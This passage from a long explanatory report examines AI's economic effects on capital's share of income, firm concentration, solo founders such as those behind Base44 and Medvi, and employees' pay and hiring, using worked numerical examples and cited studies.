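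That could take a long time. Restrepo uses a 2023 estimate that the world's computers could together perform about 10^21 operations a second, and a range of 10^16 to 10^18 for one human brain. By those figures, the computers matched 1,000 to 100,000 brains, and their total capacity would have to double 16 to 23 times to match eight billion.

Restrepo also argues that total wages can't end up lower than before AGI, because people could always set up a zone without AI and work as they used to. This assumes that people and computers are the only scarce resources, but workers today also use other machines. Renting a machine costs 56% more in the last row of the table than in the first, so people in the zone could no longer afford the equipment they need to earn their $65,000 wage. They would be guaranteed only the $20,000 they could produce without machines. Restrepo accepts that the argument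 fails when other resources are scarce, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. He sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic.

### Two replies

One reply is that returns to capital fall as owners build more of it. Albrecht (2026) points out in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that capital's share of income can reach 100% only if people become worthless at every task or capital keeps growing without limit, which requires its return to stay high enough forever. For example, if savers want 3% a year for waiting and advanced chips lose 30% of their value a year, mostly because better ones come out, investors need a return of 33% to justify adding more. If the return ever drops below that, perhaps because land or energy runs short, capital stops growing and its share might settle at 70% or 80%.

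Albrecht is right that capital taking 100% of income is an extreme case. But he finds a large rise in capital's share plausible, and a share of 80% would leave workers with a fifth of all income. His reply matters more for founders, because as long as some human work is scarce, a person who is very good at it can still gain from having more machines.

Korinek and Suh also expect that owners of compute may earn a great deal at first, perhaps for a long time, but should earn only what other investors earn once there is enough of it. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the speed of building matters. It models three scenarios in which the labour share falls from 60% to 59.4%, 56.1% or 45.2% by 2030. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. Compared with a 2030 without AI, the economy is 32% larger, total labour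 income is 0.5% higher and capital income is 81% higher.

In the same scenario, if investors add little capital when returns rise, the average wage is 9% lower than it would be without AI. If they supply all the capital demanded at the usual return, it is 30% higher. The labour share falls to 41% in the first case and 49% in the second. A boom in data centres can therefore raise wages while disappointing the investors who paid for it. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, and their model leaves out advances in robots. An institute run by Anthropic published their work.

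The other reply is that people will still want some work done by people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. If society reserves enough of them for humans, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything. Restrepo agrees that some work, such as hospitality and live performance, may stay human, but expects its pay to stop growing. He argues that enough computing could make up for the missing human touch, and asks whether parents would refuse a far better AI doctor for a sick child. He thinks a human therapist can never charge more than the machine that would replace them. The disagreement depends on whether customers would accept a machine at any price. A court may not, and a live concert is valuable partly because a person is playing, but most business services have no such protection.

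### Whether anyone could still get rich by founding a company

Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a response on his blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises L Rudolf L's argument that AI would fix people's wealth rankings in place. If AI also does the entrepreneur's work, people can no longer move up by founding a business. Everyone gets equally good investment advice from AI and earns the same return, so a person with a hundred times as much money as another stays a hundred times richer.

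Trammell and Patel expect the wealth gap to grow because they think the rich will earn higher returns. The fastest-growing companies are often private, and ordinary American savers can't buy shares in most AI startups directly, while a sovereign investor can. Private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. If the richer person earns 10% a year and the other 8%, a hundredfold gap in wealth becomes a 173-fold gap after thirty years.

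Founders and early employees now receive part of new fortunes, so people who are already wealthy don't get all of them. Trammell and Patel expect this to end when machines that someone owns do the work of entrepreneurs. Income would then be about as unequal as ownership of capital. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the US it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for ownership of public shares.

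They therefore want a steep, internationally coordinated tax on capital. Albrecht objects that workers would bear the tax while people still work alongside machines, because savers who insist on the same return after tax would invest in fewer machines and wages would drop. His objection is strongest during the transition to full automation. The case for the tax would matter most after that, when few people would have wages to lose.

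This argument describes a possible future. For now, founders with good judgement still seem to get more from AI than others do, and estimates of σ come from an economy where machines need people. But the argument suggests that a founder's shares may keep their value longer than the founder's skills do.

### Why AI might make firms larger

Even if capital's share of income didn't change, large firms could gain at the expense of small ones. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy, because people on the spot hold much of the necessary knowledge. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens this obstacle inside firms by turning local know-how into data that a head office can use and by letting the head office handle far more data.

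Their example is a café. A manager who owns the shop has a good reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because that knowledge is worth money even if they fall out with the franchise. If nobody else can acquire the knowledge, the model favours local ownership. Once sales data reveal the same thing, it favours central ownership when

λ > (N/M) × (1 + α(N+1)/(N−1))

N is the number of shops and M is the number head office can handle. λ is how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when head office coordinates their shop with others, and α is the fraction of that effort's value the manager could get alone. If there are 100 shops, head office can handle 25 and α is 0.1, λ must exceed 4.4. If AI lets head office handle all 100, λ must exceed only 1.1. Meeting this condition is enough to make central ownership better, but it can sometimes be better even when the condition isn't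 met.

Retailers moved in this direction long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store stocked.

The opposite argument, that AI shrinks firms by making it cheaper to buy work from outside, relies on some of the same technology. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that head office's knowledge can be transferred too. An independent café could subscribe to a forecasting service as good as the franchise's and no longer need the franchise. They still expect central control to prevail where shops depend heavily on one another, as in a chain that moves stock between them. They also think people will keep an advantage in rare situations that leave little data, and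 that laws may require human decisions.

The two predictions conflict less than they seem to, because they are based on different measures of firm size. A billion-dollar company run by a founder with AI agents and no staff would have a tiny payroll and complete central control, but its sales would make it a large firm.

### Renting the lever

Founders who use AI usually buy it from other companies, which own the models and data centres and set the price. Suppose a founder earns $500,000 in revenue, pays $100,000 for AI and has no other costs. If the price doubles, the founder's income falls from $400,000 to $300,000. But if an equally good model costs $120,000 and switching costs $10,000, the supplier can charge only about $130,000 before the founder leaves. Competition between suppliers is therefore a founder's main protection, and software that works with several models is an inexpensive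 way to make switching easier.

An AI supplier that sells a competing product is a greater danger to founders than a price rise that affects them all equally, because they can pass much of the price rise on to customers. Suppose a founder charges $20 a month for an app and pays $12 of that for AI that costs the supplier $5 to provide. The supplier makes $7 a month per customer. If it launches the same app at $14, it makes $9, and a founder who matches that price has $2 left to cover everything else.

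Suppliers can also refuse to sell. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of the coding tool Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models, after reports that OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, planned to buy Windsurf. Windsurf's chief executive said he had less than five days' notice. Anthropic was by then selling a competing tool, Claude Code. AI only partly meets Naval's test of whether a form of leverage is free of the need for permission, since anyone can sign up for a model but the supplier can withdraw it.

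### Why AI researchers' pay rose so high

Some employees of these suppliers have earned very large sums from other people's capital. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed how common such offers were.

Pay on that scale makes sense if a researcher's skill makes a huge compute budget more productive. Suppose a researcher finds a way to train equally good models with 4% less compute. The idea saves $200 million a year at a laboratory that spends $5 billion a year on training, while the same idea saves $200,000 at a university that spends $5 million.

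How much of the $200 million the researcher keeps depends on bargaining power. Several companies with similar budgets can bid the pay up towards the full saving, whereas a single company with such a budget would need to offer only slightly more than the university. Researchers have therefore gained from competition between owners of compute as well as from the compute itself. According to Restrepo, the premium disappears when AI can do the last remaining part of a researcher's job.

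### The labour share and concentration so far

Workers' share of US business output is at a record low. It was about 65% in the early 1950s, according to Hiring Lab. GDN Online reports that it fell from 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 to 52.9% in the second, the lowest since records began in 1947. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Sector* (2026), a slightly broader series, shows the share falling at an annual rate of 2.9% in the third quarter. If the measure GDN Online reports fell equally fast, it would have been about 52.5% that quarter.

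The timing of the labour share's recent fall fits the theory, but the share has been falling for decades, partly because of weaker unions and global trade. It also fluctuates from quarter to quarter, and rose at the end of 2025. The most extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues would cut the labour share by 15 percentage points in about four years, more than it has fallen in the past seventy years. The fall so far has been far slower, although they expect the scenarios to diverge mainly after 2027.

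Large firms' share of the economy has been growing for decades. The Becker Friedman Institute reports that in Australia, Canada and the United States, the top 1% of firms earned about half of all firms' net income in the 1940s and about 80% by 2000. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig put the ten largest US companies at about 38% of total stock-market value, double their share in 2010. In US retail, the four largest firms' share rose from under 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. *Economic Growth and the Rise of Large Firms* (2026) finds that the largest firms generally become more dominant as countries get richer, so AI isn't needed to explain the trend. Concentration also doesn't prove that customers are worse off, because a few large firms can still compete fiercely.

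The Becker Friedman Institute suggests that automation is part of the reason large firms have an advantage. Suppose automating a process costs $10 million and saves 5% of a firm's costs. A firm with costs of $1 billion saves $50 million a year and recovers the $10 million in under three months. One with costs of $50 million saves $2.5 million a year and needs four years. AI that firms pay for by use could remove much of this advantage, since a small firm doesn't have to build anything. The advantage remains where a firm has to connect AI to its own records, retrain staff and check the results, because those costs rise much more slowly than sales.

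## What small firms and solo founders using AI have earned

Startups avoid much of the cost of fitting AI into an existing business because they have no old records to connect or staff to retrain. If AI gives small firms a lot of leverage, the effect should therefore show up early in young companies' staff numbers and revenue.

### Smaller teams at similar valuations

Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, compared startups built around AI with other startups of the same age and industry. Their first sample is the companies that Y Combinator, a startup investment programme, accepted from 2020 to 2024. HRD's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* reports nearly 2,900 firms in that sample and tens of thousands in a second, drawn from the investment database PitchBook. Kim and Koning linked both samples to records of who worked at each firm and in what job.

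In the Y Combinator sample, AI-native firms had 25% fewer staff than the others and about the same valuations. In the PitchBook sample, they had 12% fewer staff. Engineers' share of the staff was 13% larger, while the shares of entry-level workers and managers were each about 15% smaller.

When a team shrinks, a group can make up a larger share of it and still have fewer people. For a hypothetical startup of 20, the percentages give roughly these numbers. The categories overlap, since an engineer can also be a beginner.

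| | Other startup | AI-native startup | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 20 | 15 | −25% |
| Engineers | 8 | 6.8 | −15% |
| Entry-level workers | 4 | 2.6 | −36% |
| Managers | 3 | 1.9 | −36% |

At equal valuations, the AI-native firm, with 15 employees instead of 20, is worth a third more per employee. That is a sizeable difference, but it is far from one person doing the work of a firm.

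A high valuation may not mean more profit. A valuation is what investors paid for part of the company, scaled up to the whole, and it mostly reflects what they hope the company will earn. The smaller team may not be cheaper. According to The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds*, AI-native firms hire more senior people, more graduates of elite universities and more people in Silicon Valley. Fifteen employees at $200,000 cost as much as 20 at $150,000, and the AI-native firm also has to pay for its AI.

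The founders of these AI-native startups chose to build on AI. They may be more experienced or better connected than other founders, and could have run lean companies without it. Investors have also been keen on AI, so two firms with the same valuation may not have equally good businesses. Most startups now use some AI at work, so the comparison is partly between firms that sell AI and firms that only use it.

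Kim and Koning think it matters a good deal whether a startup uses AI to speed up its own workers (the process channel) or sells a product that does the work itself (the product channel). If a startup's bookkeepers each look after 50 clients and AI doubles their speed, 1,000 clients need 10 bookkeepers instead of 20, but 10,000 clients still need 100. If the startup instead sells a program that keeps the books, and one person can handle the problems of 2,000 clients, 10,000 clients need five people. From product descriptions and job advertisements, Kim and Koning conclude that the product channel is a primary way startups expand skilled office work without hiring many skilled office workers. An AI product is therefore a lot like ordinary software, except that every use costs money for computing.

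### An experiment with 515 startups

A randomised experiment avoids the problem that founders who choose AI differ from those who don't. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports one with 515 high-growth startups. All of them received technical training. They also received a separate package worth $25,000, including credits for AI models, according to *The Mapping Problem*, a reader's notes on the full paper. A randomly chosen group attended workshops on how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship. One case in the AI workshops was a software-testing service that used AI to build tools it could reuse for every client, so each new client took less labour.

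The startups that heard the case studies found 44% more uses for AI than the others, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and had 1.9 times the revenue. They wanted 39.5% less outside investment and no more staff.

Because both groups had the same AI, the experiment measured the value of knowing where to use it. Kim, Kim and Koning call the difficulty of working out where to use AI the mapping problem. A founder who uses AI only to draft emails and answer customers gains less than one who uses the same subscription to redesign the company. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a field-services startup that replaced the chain of dispatcher, scheduler, bookkeeper and debt collector with a sequence of AI modules. Another startup built a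 system to sort tenders, check bids for compliance and price them. It hired no technical staff, and its revenue went from nothing to $40,000, from four customers, during the programme.

The revenue gains were largest in the top tenth of firms, so the average is a poor guide to what a typical firm gained. If nine startups earn $1,000 each and a tenth earns $11,000, their average is $2,000. If the tenth earned $29,000 instead, the average would rise to $3,800, or 1.9 times as much, even though the other nine earned no more than before. Founders can't tell beforehand whether they will be the top earner. *The Mapping Problem* reports that neither a technical background nor earlier success with customers predicted who would gain more overall, which fits poorly with the evidence that AI helps experts most.

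Seeking less investment could be worth as much to a founder as the extra revenue, because the founder keeps more of the company. A founder who raises $500,000 for a company worth $2 million before the investment gives up 20% of it. Raising 39.5% less at the same valuation would reduce that to about 13%.

Founders reported the figures themselves each week, and those who had just heard how AI transformed other companies may have been readier to notice and report its benefits. The programme was short, so the revenue could have levelled off afterwards. *The Mapping Problem* also criticises the study for counting tasks but not mistakes. One startup had an AI agent draft plans for clinical trials, and a draft that misread a rule would still have counted as a completed task, even though the mistake could be very expensive.

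On the other hand, the tools have improved since the experiment. *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*, which appears to be the experiment's registration, dates the workshops to September and October 2025, before the improvement in coding agents that Naval places in December. But the startups sold in many different markets, so most of their rivals hadn't attended the workshops. Once every rival knows the same methods, the gain may go to customers through lower prices, as with the consultants who wrote market reports.

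### What solo founders earn

The payments company Stripe has the most detailed figures on solo founders, meaning people who start a company without cofounders. Its Atlas service sets up companies for a fee, and Carey (2026), in *Solo founding is at an all-time high*, reports that solo founders accounted for 63% of the C corporations it formed in the second quarter of 2026. (A C corporation is the form of US company that venture investors usually require.)

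Many more people are starting companies alone, but the typical solo founder is earning less. Among solo founders on Atlas, median revenue in the first six months was 23% lower in 2025 than in 2024, while in the top tenth it was 19% higher. Founders in the top tenth made 61 times as much as the median founder in 2025, up from about 34 times four years earlier.

Those percentages imply that the ratio was about 39 in 2024, so most of the widening happened in a single year. If the median founder made $2,000 in 2024, for example, the top tenth made about $79,000. A year later the figures would be $1,540 and $94,000. The fall in the median raised the ratio more than the rise at the top.

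The lower median doesn't prove that anyone's business got worse. If 500 hobbyists join 1,000 existing founders and all earn less than any of them, the median founder is now someone who used to rank at the 25th percentile, although nobody's revenue has changed. Crowded markets could also lower the median by taking customers from everyone, and Stripe's figures can't separate the two explanations. Extra hobbyists can't explain the rise at the top, because they would lower the top-tenth mark too, as the top tenth would now include 150 founders instead of 100. Some founders near the top must be earning more than their predecessors.

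AI seems to be part of the reason. Carey studied thousands of solo companies that incorporated in 2022 and 2023, and found that those whose main function depends on AI models had almost twice the revenue of the others after two years. The advantage held from about the median to the 95th percentile of revenue but almost disappeared at the 99th, so it didn't come from a few huge successes.

AI-native companies have to pay for the models they use. If one company has $200,000 in revenue and spends 40% of it on AI, it has $120,000 left. If another has $100,000 in revenue and spends 5% of it on servers, it has $95,000 left. The first company has twice the revenue, but only about 26% more is left for its founder.

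Carey also lists habits that founders in the top tenth share, but some of these are results of success. These founders sold to an average of 40 foreign countries by their second year, while founders in the middle sold to six. A company with ten customers can't sell to 40 countries. Repeat purchases are a more useful clue. Almost 30% of first-month customers at the top companies bought again the next month, compared with 8% at the middle ones. An AI agent can help a founder build a product quickly, but if only 8% of customers return, building faster is unlikely to be what the founder needs.

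Lower building costs do let founders make more attempts. Marc Lou, whom Carey quotes, has founded 34 startups alone. If each had an independent 5% chance of becoming a hit, the chance of at least one hit would be about 83%, compared with 40% for ten attempts.

Cofounders still help. Solo companies earned more revenue than teams early on, but after two years the top tenth of teams earned 53% more than the top tenth of solo founders, even after accounting for investors' money. Among companies that had raised no outside money, the gap at the 99th percentile was only 5%. Kim and Kang, in *Generative AI Expands Solo Entrepreneurial Entry, Yet Team Advantage Persists*, found something similar in more than 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people post new products and vote on them. The release of ChatGPT brought a sharp rise in launches, especially by solo entrepreneurs, but teams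 continued to dominate the top ranks.

A team can earn more than a solo founder while each of its members earns less. If two cofounders bring in 53% more revenue than a solo founder and split everything equally, each gets about 77% as much as the solo founder. The share per founder is the more useful comparison for someone deciding whether to work alone, while an investor cares about the total.

Stripe earns money when people start companies and take payments, so it has a reason to make solo founding look attractive. Its data covers revenue but not costs, the founder's hours or the salary the founder gave up. Carey's comparison also required two years of revenue data, which probably excludes many companies that failed sooner. The typical solo founder may therefore have done worse than the middle group.

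### How solo a solo business is

Statistics often mix solo founders, who can have a hundred employees, with solopreneurs, who have no employees but can still pay other people for work.

In *Solo Founders Report 2025*, Walker and Shad (2025) used records from Carta, which manages equity for startups, and found that the share of new US startups with one founder rose from 23.7% in 2019 to 36.3% in the first half of 2025. Solo founders hire their first employee sooner than teams do (a median of 399 days against 480), presumably because they have nobody to share the work with. Both medians have risen, which is consistent with AI delaying the need to hire.

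Solo founders started 30% of the startups founded in 2024 but received only 14.7% of the cash startups raised that year in priced rounds, in which investors buy shares at an agreed price. The comparison is rough because much of the cash went to companies founded earlier, when solo founders were rarer.

The US Census Bureau is the main source on solopreneurs. *Business Owners and the Self-Employed*, one of its working papers, puts the number of owners of businesses without employees at 33 million. In *The age of the solopreneur*, a post by Stripe's economists, Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank (2026) report that growth in applications to start a business sped up again in late 2024. Nearly all the growth came from businesses less likely to hire, while applications from those likely to hire stayed fairly flat.

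People file business applications for many reasons. Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (2026) reports that tax changes pushed some sellers on Etsy and eBay to register businesses they were already running. Tax changes can't be the whole explanation, because Tedeschi and colleagues found that registrations have risen since 2017 by about 40% in Australia, 70% in Finland and 80% in France. The rise began years before ChatGPT but sped up in 2025. In the Hoover Institution's *AI-Powered Business Formation* (2026), the economist Liya Palagashvili presents evidence that AI has helped one-person businesses grow in the United States since 2024. Overall, AI looks more like one of several causes of the rise than the main one.

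The number of high-earning solopreneurs has grown too. Carey reports that a third more solopreneurs earn above $100,000 a year than in 2022, and The Peak's *Solopreneur businesses are on the rise* cites Stripe's finding that the number earning above $1 million more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. These counts are hard to check because, as Tedeschi and colleagues concede, Stripe can't tell from its sign-ups which businesses have employees. Older official counts don't reliably show the trend either. Until 2022, the Census Bureau classified any business above a certain revenue as an employer, even if the business reported having no staff. When the bureau raised its revenue thresholds, the recorded number of high-earning solo businesses jumped as a result.

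Stripe's figures for all businesses, solo or not, suggest that much of the improvement came before AI agents. Businesses that joined in 2025 were about 30% more likely than those that joined in 2023 to take in $1 million within a year, and about three times as likely as those that joined in 2019. So the chance more than doubled between the 2019 and 2023 groups.

A million dollars in sales can also mean a modest income. Someone who buys goods for $900,000 and resells them for $1 million has $100,000 left before advertising and tax. Many solopreneurs pay for other people's work too. Gusto's *Not So Solo* estimates that US businesses without employees pay contractors $72.3 billion a year, or about $2,400 per business. About a quarter of the solopreneurs it studied spend more than 25% of their revenue this way. Gusto sells payroll services to small businesses, so it benefits from attention to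 these payments, but any measure of what one person produces alone should account for them.

### Base44

Base44 is the best-known AI company sold by a solo founder. Maor Shlomo, an Israeli programmer, built it in early 2025 as a tool that turns written instructions into working apps. It had about 250,000 users within six months, and in June the website builder Wix bought it for about $80 million. Shlomo had no cofounders or outside investors, but he had eight employees by the time of the sale, and about $25 million of the price went to them as bonuses for staying on.

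That leaves $55 million, or 69% of the price, for a founder who had worked on the company for half a year. Few founders who hire a large team and sell shares three times keep close to that percentage. The company made a profit of $189,000 in May, or about $2.3 million a year at that rate, so Wix paid roughly 35 times annual profit. As with WhatsApp, the buyer was paying mostly for expected growth. The sale also came early, and a founder whose product rivals can copy has a good reason to sell while it is still ahead.

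### Medvi

Medvi, an online seller of weight-loss drugs, came much closer to a billion dollars. Matthew Gallagher started it in Los Angeles, and his brother Elliot is its only other full-time employee. Its revenue was $401 million in 2025 and was on course for $1.8 billion in 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Fake doctor ads ignite firestorm for GLP-1 marketer* (2026). The New York Times, which saw the company's accounts, first reported the figures in April. Sam Altman, who had forecast a one-person billion-dollar company, told the newspaper he had won his bet, according to Moneywise.

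Medvi's revenue of $401 million is about $200 million per employee, more than a thousand times WhatsApp's figure in 2013. But people who weren't employees did most of the work. Buntz (2026), in *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi*, reports that Gallagher used AI for much of the company's own work, along with contract engineers, account managers and outside agencies. Two other companies, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, handled the doctors, pharmacies, shipping and legal compliance. EMARKETER describes Medvi as a middleman that runs the marketing and the website.

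A rough estimate shows how much labour that leaves out. Medvi reported 250,000 customers by the end of 2025. If a clinician spent 15 minutes on each, that would take 62,500 hours, or about 31 people working full-time for a year. If each customer received six parcels that took ten minutes each to prepare, that would take another 125 people. These times are guesses, but any reasonable guess would give a workforce far larger than two.

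The $401 million, about $1,600 per customer, also had to pay for those people, the drugs and the advertising. The company's possible value depends on how much profit was left. The profit margins below are hypothetical, and 15 times profit is a generous price for a company with Medvi's legal problems.

| Profit as a share of revenue | Profit on $401 million | Value at 15 times profit |
|---|---|---|
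| 5% | $20 million | $300 million |
| 10% | $40 million | $600 million |
| 15% | $60 million | $900 million |

Medvi would need a margin of about 17% on its 2025 sales to be worth $1 billion. On sales of $1.8 billion, a 4% margin would be enough if buyers believed the sales would last.

There are good reasons to doubt that they will. Medvi sells compounded drugs, which pharmacies mix and which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved. Federal law generally bars pharmacies from copying approved drugs but makes exceptions, including during shortages. The FDA declared the shortages of the two main drugs over in December 2024 and February 2025. Many sellers then added ingredients such as vitamin B12 and argued that the result wasn't a copy. In April 2026, the agency said such a mixture might still count as a copy.

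The FDA had also sent Medvi a warning letter in February, six weeks before the newspaper profile. The agency objected to claims that the products had the same active ingredient as Wegovy and Ozempic, which falsely implied FDA approval, and to wording that suggested Medvi made the drugs itself. Medvi replied that the website belonged to an outside marketing agency and that it had never received a letter. Buntz points out that Medvi's company name and address appear in the letter. Medvi was not the only recipient. Fierce Pharma's *FDA ramps up crackdown on GLP-1 drug compounding* reports a batch of 30 warning letters to online clinics.

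Buntz found more than 5,000 active Medvi advertisements on Meta's platforms in early April, many under the names of doctors who seem not to exist, including a "Professor Albust Dongledore". Gallagher said that perhaps 30% of the advertising ran through affiliates, outsiders who earn a commission on sales, and that the company worked to take down fake doctors when it found them. He also admitted that Medvi's first website had used AI to put new faces on other people's before-and-after photographs. After journalists asked about the advertisements, the number of active ones fell to about 2,800.

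A class action filed in California in March accuses Medvi of benefiting from spam emails and seeks $1,000 per email for at least 100,000 people. If the court awarded that amount for one email per person, Medvi would owe at least $100 million, about a quarter of its 2025 revenue. The plaintiffs have not proved their case.

Gallagher argues that selling through outside doctors and pharmacies has made care easier to get and pushed drug companies to lower their prices. That may be true of the industry, but Medvi's own contribution is much less clear. According to another lawsuit, in which Medvi is not a defendant, it was one of at least a dozen nearly identical online shops that sold the same product through OpenLoop. Customers of one could easily have bought from another. Medvi differed in how much advertising it could produce with so few people, and AI makes misleading advertisements as cheap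 to produce as honest ones. Catalini and colleagues worry about this kind of case, in which a founder saves money by not checking and customers bear most of the harm.

### Whether a one-person billion-dollar company exists

The answer in December 2026 depends on whom the definition counts.

| Definition | Does one exist? |
|---|---|
| One founder, any number of employees, worth $1 billion | Yes, several |
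| One founder, no employees, worth $1 billion | None publicly known |
| One founder, no employees, $1 billion in yearly sales | None publicly known |
| The same, with no contractors or outside firms doing the work | None publicly known |

Walker and Shad describe Vercel, a web-development company, and Polymarket, a betting market, as solo-led. Investors valued each at several billion dollars in 2025. Both have employees, so these examples show only that a company can reach that size without cofounders, which was also possible before AI.

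Medvi comes closest to the third definition, but it has two employees, and its $1.8 billion was a projection for a year that has not ended. It doesn't meet the second because no known sale or funding round has valued it. Altman's forecast was about a company's worth and Amodei's was about a company with one employee, so Medvi would not fulfil either forecast as originally stated.

Only the fourth definition measures what a person can produce with AI instead of with other people. Under the second and third definitions, a founder who dismissed ten employees and rehired them as contractors would have a one-person company, even though the work was the same.

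## What AI does to employees' pay, jobs and bargaining power

An employee who uses AI can produce more, which gives the employer a reason to pay more. But the employer may also need fewer people and find each of them easier to replace. Both can happen because pay depends on output, on what the employee could earn elsewhere, and on what the employer would lose if the employee left.

### How pay can fall when output doubles

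Suppose a copywriter produces $120,000 worth of work a year and could earn $60,000 elsewhere. A less experienced replacement would produce $100,000 and cost $60,000, leaving the employer $40,000. The employer therefore gains by keeping the copywriter at any salary below $80,000. If they split the difference between $60,000 and $80,000, the copywriter earns $70,000.

AI then doubles the copywriter's output. What happens to pay depends on how much AI does for the replacement.

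| | Before AI | AI makes up for inexperience | AI works best with experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copywriter's output | $120,000 | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| Replacement's output | $100,000 | $236,000 | $160,000 |
| Replacement's pay | $60,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| Most the employer would pay the copywriter | $80,000 | $54,000 | $140,000 |
| Copywriter's best offer elsewhere | $60,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
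| Copywriter's pay | $70,000 | $52,000 | $120,000 |

If AI makes up for inexperience, many more people can do the job, so the copywriter earns 26% less despite producing twice as much. If AI works best with experience, rival employers also want experienced copywriters, and their pay rises by 71%. The cost of the AI doesn't affect pay here, because the employer pays it whoever does the job.

As with the market reports, the number of jobs depends on how much more customers buy. If they want no more copy than before, the employer needs half as many copywriters, and those who leave compete for jobs elsewhere.

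Freelancers feel such changes first because they agree a new price for every job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research on an online work platform where, four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. It also cites research that found demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24%.

### Startups after ChatGPT

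In *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) followed 94,789 US startups founded between 2018 and 2021. The average startup had 11 employees, $3.1 million in funding and annual sales of $686,000. They used LinkedIn profiles to identify the jobs people held at each startup just before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, then estimated what share of the tasks in those jobs generative AI could do. Because this share, called exposure, depends only on those earlier jobs, nothing a startup did later could change it.

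After ChatGPT's release, employment fell by about 8% at fully exposed startups, where AI could in principle do every task, compared with startups that had no exposure. Hardly any startup is fully exposed, though. The average was 31%, at which the same estimate implies a fall of about 2.4%, or a quarter of one job in a company of 11. (Gupta and colleagues give 3.1% for a typical startup, using a higher exposure of 40.5%.)

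Startups shrank because more people left, while hiring barely changed. The losses were mainly among junior staff and people in implementation roles, such as coding and analysis. For every 100 people who would normally have left, a fully exposed startup lost about 125. Departures followed by at least six months without a job rose by 11, and departures into lower-paid jobs rose by 21. Moves into better-paid jobs didn't rise, and almost none of the extra leavers started companies. Pay is an estimate based on job title, seniority, employer and place, so a "lower-paid" job means a kind of job that usually pays less.

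Fully exposed startups did well. They made 64% more contributions to their code on GitHub, were about 25% more likely to rank in the top fifth for sales, and were 21% more likely to raise venture capital. The code figure measures volume and covers only a fifth of the startups, but the sales and funding results also suggest they did well. The estimated salary bill fell by 8.6%, slightly more than employment did. These figures show no sign that the remaining staff shared in the gain, although estimated salaries can't show individual raises or share grants.

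Employment at fully exposed startups fell by about 19% where founders had computer science degrees and about 14% where they had coding experience, compared with 3% to 5% where founders were non-technical. Neither previous experience of starting a company nor venture funding made a clear difference. In the years after ChatGPT's release, replacing staff with AI apparently took technical skill. Coding agents that anyone can instruct may since have narrowed the gap between technical and non-technical founders.

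New firms made up for most of the lost jobs. In industries and states with high exposure, founders started 6% more companies, and total startup employment fell by only 0.5%, too little to distinguish from no change. Simintzi, one of the researchers, says in UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* that "we can create not more jobs, but more firms". But managers' share of startup jobs rose by half a percentage point, so a junior analyst who lost a job might not qualify for one of the new ones.

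The timing is one reason for caution, because employment began to fall in the first quarter after ChatGPT's release, when few companies had had time to reorganise around a chatbot and many technology firms were already cutting staff. Gupta and colleagues compare startups within the same industry and state to address this, and still find a fall when they leave out technology industries. Their result also applies mainly to young firms. Among companies at least 25 years old, the effect was slightly positive overall, though the largest also cut staff.

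### Fewer openings for young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks employment in the records of ADP, a payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It ranks occupations by exposure to AI and divides them into fifths. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

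At these firms, unlike at the startups, the gap came from less hiring, and separations did not rise. ADP's clients tend to be larger, and a large firm can shrink a group of jobs by not filling vacancies. Young people lost the most ground in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI, while employment was flat or rising in those where people mostly use AI to help them work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge from books and courses more easily than knowledge gained through practice, which young workers have had little time to acquire.

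Their critics have several other explanations. Exposed jobs mostly employ graduates, and adjusting for education halves the gap between the most and least exposed occupations, from 18% to 9%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, since formal education teaches the kind of knowledge that AI reproduces. Young people's employment in exposed jobs also boomed during the pandemic in 2020, and about 13 points of the 30-point relative fall since then only reversed that boom. ADP's clients may also be unrepresentative. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13% in the payroll data but only 2%, within the margin of error, in the government's American Community Survey.

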